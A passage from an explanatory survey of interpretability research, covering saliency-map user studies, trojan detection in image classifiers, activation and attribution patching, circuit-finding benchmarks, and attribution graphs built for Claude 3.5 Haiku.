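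- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those of a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was about 0.001. The maps looked alike because both showed the outline of the garment, while the scores were essentially unrelated.

In the accompanying user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the classifier. Depending on the kind of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant classifier highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended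 it anyway. Participants rejected the classifiers with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might depend more on maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

### When nobody mentions the cue

In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

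When the image contained a tag and the network relied on it, the maps usually highlighted the tag, but they often highlighted it for clean networks too. The table gives the similarity between the map and a reference that marks only the tag.

| Task | Gradient map, network uses the tag | Gradient map, clean network | Integrated gradients, network uses the tag | Integrated gradients, clean network |
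|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the reference slightly better for the clean network than for the one with the bug. One likely reason is that gradient maps tend to trace sharp edges, like those of a tag, even in untrained networks. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

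A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of buggy and clean networks on ordinary images. They concluded that the methods don't reveal a cue the user doesn't know about, but the numbers are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale. So the maps did differ, but an engineer normally has no clean network to compare with and wouldn't know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

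The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some got a warning about possible spurious cues. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Buggy, no warning | Buggy, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
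| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag". Only participants who had been warned and saw these scores rejected the buggy classifier. This is unsurprising because someone had already chosen the right concept to test.

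Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. This is fair if success means that people reject the buggy classifier. But the SmoothGrad maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean classifier's at 4, so they made people somewhat more cautious about the buggy one.

### Hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues planted a different kind of bug, called a trojan, in which a specific trigger causes a specific wrong answer. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made their network classify the photograph as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. Of their 12 trojans, some were triggered by small patches like the smiley face, some by a change in the style of the whole picture, and some by ordinary objects such as a fork.

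They tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

In practice, a user may have no image with the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis methods, which construct an image or patch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. For each trojan, participants used these images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had 100 participants. No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half of the time on average, and none generally worked for the style trojans.

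These methods at least search for evidence that isn't in the user's images, which a saliency map can't do. Casper and colleagues point out that the test covers only 12 trojans, and that training usually links a planted trigger to its answer very strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find.

Better maps may still help with bugs that do appear in the data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a spurious cue and found that a smoothed, squared version of integrated gradients highlighted it better than ordinary integrated gradients. That version also did better in separate tests of faithfulness.

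### When explanations helped people

Some user studies have found clear benefits. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without machine learning expertise to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first was trained on messages with misleading signals such as headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of the test messages but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages. The second was trained on cleaned messages and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Test accuracy favored the first classifier, but most participants who saw explanations chose the second, which worked better on the new pages.

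Participants also improved the worse classifier by marking words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in total, it did much better on the new web pages.

The choice of examples mattered too. The researchers added up the absolute scores W of each word j over all the documents i to get its overall importance:

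Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

A program then repeatedly picked the document whose explanation added the greatest total importance from words not yet covered. If two documents had explanations based on "God" and "host", it would show one and then pick a document with a different explanation. People chose the better classifier more often with these documents than with random ones.

These results are consistent with the image studies. People can easily see that a highlighted author's name is a bad reason to classify a text as atheist, but a highlighted patch of an X-ray may need interpretation. How much the maps help also depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which relevance maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its answers on new images.

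### Where, what and why

A saliency map shows where in the image the evidence is. The user has to work out what cue the network is using there and why that cue predicts the label. This was fairly easy in the horse pictures because the highlighted corner contained a visible tag. If a map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the cue could be a marker, the position of the shoulders, the brightness of the border, or a trace left by the scanner.

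Lapuschkin and colleagues had the same problem with a network that played video pinball. The maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers learned only by watching the game that the network was scoring without limit by nudging the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch.

Some cues have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Both affect the whole image, so a saliency map could highlight the lungs, as a doctor would hope, while the network responds to their sharpness.

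The user also has to look at an image that contains the cue. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so someone who looked at ten random horse pictures would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one tag. Casper and colleagues added each patch trigger to only one in 3,000 training images, so someone who inspected 100 random images would have a 3% chance of seeing a given trigger. A user who already knows the cue can avoid this problem by selecting or making images that contain it.

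### Confirming a suspected cue

The most direct test of a suspected cue is to remove it from some images and add it to others, as with the snow in the wolf photograph. The two edits can give different results. A network that has learned to use both the horse and the tag may still recognise a horse without a tag, but it may also classify a car with a tag as a horse.

Exchanging the tag for one from another image gives a more natural picture than covering it with a grey box. A single striking example isn't enough, though. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance over many images with a spurious score:

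score = P(network answers j after adding the cue, given that it did not answer j before)

If an investigator pastes a tag onto 200 photographs that the network didn't classify as horses, and the network then classifies 180 of them as horses, the score is 0.9. The 2022 study counted a network as relying on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class tested.

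Testing a network at another hospital is a useful further check, but it can miss cues that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses it will look reliable at both.

Retraining can sometimes remove a confirmed cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier so that it couldn't use the direction of the X-ray beam, and the classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. Such corrections need at least some training images in which the cue and the disease don't go together. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School that they don't work when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from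 another. The remaining option is then to collect better data.

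## How is a decision traced to parts inside the model?

Swapping the markers on two X-rays showed how much a COVID-19 classifier relied on them. Activation patching is the same kind of experiment inside a network. The investigator copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts responsible, an investigator could switch off one part at a time. But the activations also carry other information, for example that the text is in English, so a part whose loss ruins the answer may have nothing to do with the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest:

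1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved clean value. All later layers work with the altered value.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "Rome".

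Testing one part takes three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains, and each further part takes one more.

A common measure is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose this gap is 3 on the clean run and −1 on the corrupted run, and that patching one head into the corrupted run raises it to 2. Then

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = ¾

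The shares of different parts needn't add up to 1. A late head can restore most of the answer just because its clean activation already contains the results of earlier parts.

Investigators can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see what breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads, A and B, both feed the answer:

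| | One clean activation copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted activation copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Nothing changes | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | Nothing changes |

Someone who tests single heads in only one direction can therefore miss both of them.

Patching also finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals parts that distinguish the two people, but misses any part involved in establishing that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs.

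### A circuit in GPT-2

The best-known use of patching is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

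Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends along a chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. The corrupted sentences had three unrelated names in place of the original ones. After finding the heads that directly affect the logits, the team looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. In the order in which the model uses them, the main groups are:

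- **Duplicate token heads** look from the second "John" back to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads provide the same signal by another route, with the help of previous token heads, which store information about each word at the position after it.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
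- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name, and backup name movers, which take over if an experimenter switches off the regular ones. In total, the circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a word position.

Evidence other than patching also supports the labels. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

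They then tested the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average logit gap, M the full model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with three random names.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The circuit's gap was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

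**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either is enough. One of them alone is faithful, but if we remove it from the model, the model still works, while nothing remains of our explanation. The team therefore removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and measured

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

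This difference was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which the team searched for the worst sets and found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

**Minimality** means that every head is needed. For each head, the team found other heads to remove first, so that also removing that head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original value. All 26 heads met this threshold, though some contributed little.

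Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers had a gap within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. By that measure it was the better circuit, but removing parts at random and in whole groups quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" should make it pick the wrong name more often. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an added sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. Their account also covers only the attention heads, but the model needs the MLPs after the first layer to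 do the task.

### Attribution patching

Testing 144 heads is quick, but an investigator may want to test every neuron at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such parts in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one by one would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

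estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient

For a part with many numbers, the program multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds the results. This is gradient times the difference from a baseline, using the other prompt as the baseline and internal parts instead of pixels. Two forward passes provide the activations for every part, and one backward pass provides the gradients.

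The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. For a nonlinear case, suppose the head in the Colosseum example has a single activation a, which is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The head adds 3 · min(a, 1) to the logit gap, and the rest of the model adds 0 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The gap is still 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and 2 after patching.

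| Patch | True change in the gap | Slope × change in activation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value into the corrupted run | +3 | 3 × 2 | +6 |
| Corrupted value into the clean run | −3 | 0 × (−2) | 0 |

The estimate is twice the true effect in one direction and misses the head completely in the other. Saturation causes these errors, just as it makes plain gradient maps miss the snow in the wolf photograph.

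Integrated gradients corrects both estimates by using the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1.5. Multiplying that by 2 gives the true effect of 3. But the method takes several times as much computation.

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for attribution patching to miss important parts, and their version, AtP*, has a fix for each. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head is choosing between two words, and one matches 6 points better than the other, so it gets a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted run makes that word match 6 points worse than the other, its weight falls to 0.002. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03 because the slope at the start is so small. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

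The gradient estimate can also be wrong when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.1. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −9.9, the estimate is 10, the direct effect alone.

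Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to choose which parts to test first, then measure the top candidates' effects by actually patching them. This reveals parts whose effects were overestimated. To check for underestimated effects, they patch random groups of the remaining parts, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For indirect objects in GPT-2, the average error was 18%. In one case, attribution patching underestimated a head's effect 4.4 times and ranked it 27th when it was really 7th. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the response:

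estimated effect = slope · change + ½ · curvature · change²

For example, if the response is 4a − a² and a goes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 3. The slope alone gives 4, and adding half the curvature of −2 corrects this to 3. Applying the correction in five smaller steps cut the error in GPT-2 to 3.0%, about the same as integrated gradients. But on factual questions in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

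Another approach replaces the gradient with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes no extra passes. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimates from this method and from attribution patching with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This was an especially bad case for attribution patching, but RelP did better across all eight models tested.

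### Automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Programs can search for circuits by scoring the connections, called edges, between parts. Each part of a transformer takes the sum of earlier parts' outputs as its input, so a program can replace one term and leave the others unchanged.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC, a method Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC patches edges and repeatedly removes those with the smallest effect on the output. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC is slow because it has to run the model to measure these effects.

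Edge attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input. It then keeps the edges with the highest scores. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how later researchers added integrated gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

The result depends on what replaces the removed parts, just as image attributions depend on the baseline. Researchers can use zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of the search methods.

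### Comparing the methods

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits under the same conditions. It uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method produces circuits that range from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark scores each circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from a corrupted prompt and calculating the share of the logit gap that the circuit restores.

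The benchmark turns these shares into two scores. The performance score is the average share over all sizes, and higher is better. The distance score is the average distance of the share from 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance score for explaining everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour, so it is probably more useful for debugging. The table gives some of the distance scores.

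| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

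Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Scoring whole parts did badly, probably because including a part brings in all its outgoing edges, which leaves less room for others.

Exact patching was sometimes much worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Patching also measures the effect of one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

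Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. Combining the scores of several methods raised the performance score for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for edges whose scores kept the same sign across different samples of the data. Their circuits matched or beat the best earlier distance scores, where lower is better, in several cases. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, however, they scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for edge attribution patching.

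As of September 2026, Matryoshka attribution (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led on performance, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each part through training. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps the highest-scoring parts mostly intact, blends the others towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer.

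A perfect copy of the model would score only about 1, but a circuit can score higher by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. In the Colosseum example, a circuit with a logit gap of 5 would restore (5 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 1.5 times the original difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and point out that large circuits dominate the score, since sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of the average. Their method was better than integrated gradients or close behind it on their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the right answer stays ahead.

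In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared Matryoshka attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores sets of parts together. Over 12 combinations of model and task, with circuits made of whole parts, the average distance score was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. They say Matryoshka attribution's lead in performance comes mostly from overshooting the original model. However, its small circuits did restore more of the behaviour.

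They also tested removing the circuit, in a separate comparison on 15 combinations of model and task. They scored each method by how much of the behaviour disappeared, giving more weight to small circuits. JuntaLearner scored 0.65, real patching of each head 0.64 and Matryoshka attribution 0.55. Removing some of the circuits found by Matryoshka attribution and edge attribution patching damaged other tasks more than the intended one, so a circuit that can reproduce a faulty behaviour is not necessarily the right one to remove to switch it off.

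## How does an attribution graph explain a language model's answer?

The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects consists of attention heads, and researchers needed many separate experiments to find out what each head does. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that instead builds a diagram, called an attribution graph, from features, which people can often label. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and traces one output token back through the model's features to the words of the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

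### Replacing the MLP layers

It is hard to follow a feature through an MLP layer, because the layer's neurons are nonlinear and often polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate all the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

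a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The imitated MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that ŷ has to match the real MLP output y. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.

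A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, produces shorter graphs than a separate transcoder for each layer. With separate transcoders, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the shorter one leaves this out. If the model does work that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

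### A copy that is exact for one prompt

When the transcoder replaces every MLP layer, its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by building a "local replacement model", which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and then make three changes to the version with the transcoder:

- They fix all attention weights at the values from the original run.
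- They do the same for normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each layer, by fixing the numbers it divides by.
- At each layer and token, they add an error term, y − ŷ, which makes up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.

On this prompt, the copy now has exactly the same logits as the original, but that isn't evidence that the features are right. The logits would also match if the transcoder's features were never active, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. How well the graph explains the answer depends on how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms.

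Freezing these parts makes everything between one feature and the next linear. Unlike in attribution patching, the slope therefore gives the exact contribution, but only within the copy.

### Computing the edges

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

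where a_s is the source's activation and w is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input. To compute w, the program takes the vectors that the source writes, passes them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and multiplies the result by the vector that the target reads. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, one backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges. These edges add up to the target's input before the threshold:

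h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4 and two incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The input is 5, which is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 5. The edges divide these 5 units correctly, but they don't give the effect of removing a source. Without "Texas", the input would be 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0 rather than to 2. Removing "say a capital" would also bring it to 0. Shapley values and leave-one-out differ in the same way for the phrase "not bad".

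### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, the program takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the logit for "Austin", and "Texas" supplies another tenth directly, the total influence of "Texas" on the logit is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

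Researchers then label the features by hand and merge those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, in a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers merge the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The simplified diagrams in both papers therefore depend on the researchers' judgement about what is interesting.

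### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in the graph of both a path through Texas and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses it. On the path through Texas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".

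They then tested the two-step route in the original model by inhibiting groups of features, which means setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

In one test, the researchers built a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibiting the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

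The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, since the graphs predicted one word out of the whole vocabulary. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features rather than the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to change them.

Graphs can also reveal unexpected steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

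### How closely the copy follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues ran most of their numerical checks on the 18-layer model. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder and left out the error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The error terms are therefore needed to reproduce the model's answer on the other half.

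Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on those terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt. In one representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because a path can't be traced back past an error term. If 80% of the input at every step came from features or tokens, only 51% of the influence would remain after three steps (0.8³). With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design mainly helps by keeping paths short.

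Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the model responds to changes as the graph predicts, which these scores don't measure. They switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the copy and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. They matched much less closely after further layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the copy's normalisation is frozen, while the original model rescales its residual stream after a change. Short paths through a graph are therefore more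 trustworthy than long ones.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are the successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

### Interventions that can hardly fail

Some experiments support a graph less strongly than they appear to. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit for a word. The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect of what A writes on what B reads. If the researcher inhibits A while keeping the attention weights frozen, B's input has to fall by nearly the predicted amount, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect comes "for free". The real test is whether C and the output also change as predicted.

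So when inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas", part of that effect may be built in, as may part of the 0.72 correlation. The fact that the answer changes to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important check.

The researchers also have some freedom in these experiments. They usually try making the change over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. They often have to set features to negative values because setting them to zero doesn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

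Inhibiting features doesn't always change the output as the explanation predicts. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one route works out the last digit and others work out the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the routes are separate better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

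### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For some answers, that reason is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The graph correctly traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but it didn't explain why attention went to that option rather than the others.

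Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair in July 2025. Before softmax, an attention head's score for a pair of positions depends on the product of their two residual streams. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

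Here i indexes the features at the query position (the one attending), j indexes those at the key position (the one attended to), v is a feature's direction, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Suppose a feature for "needs a multiple-choice answer" has an activation of 2, a "correct answer" feature on one option has an activation of 3, and the factor in brackets is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If nothing else differs between the options, softmax gives that option about 20 times as much attention as one without the feature (e³ ≈ 20). Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify which heads to examine.

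For the question about the war, the important heads tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. But they couldn't work out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku confirms that a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended strongly when the colour and the object fitted together, and others when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one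 might expect.

To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and are local slopes again, with the usual risk of error. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions, although the researchers can inspect the attention scores for those positions by hand.

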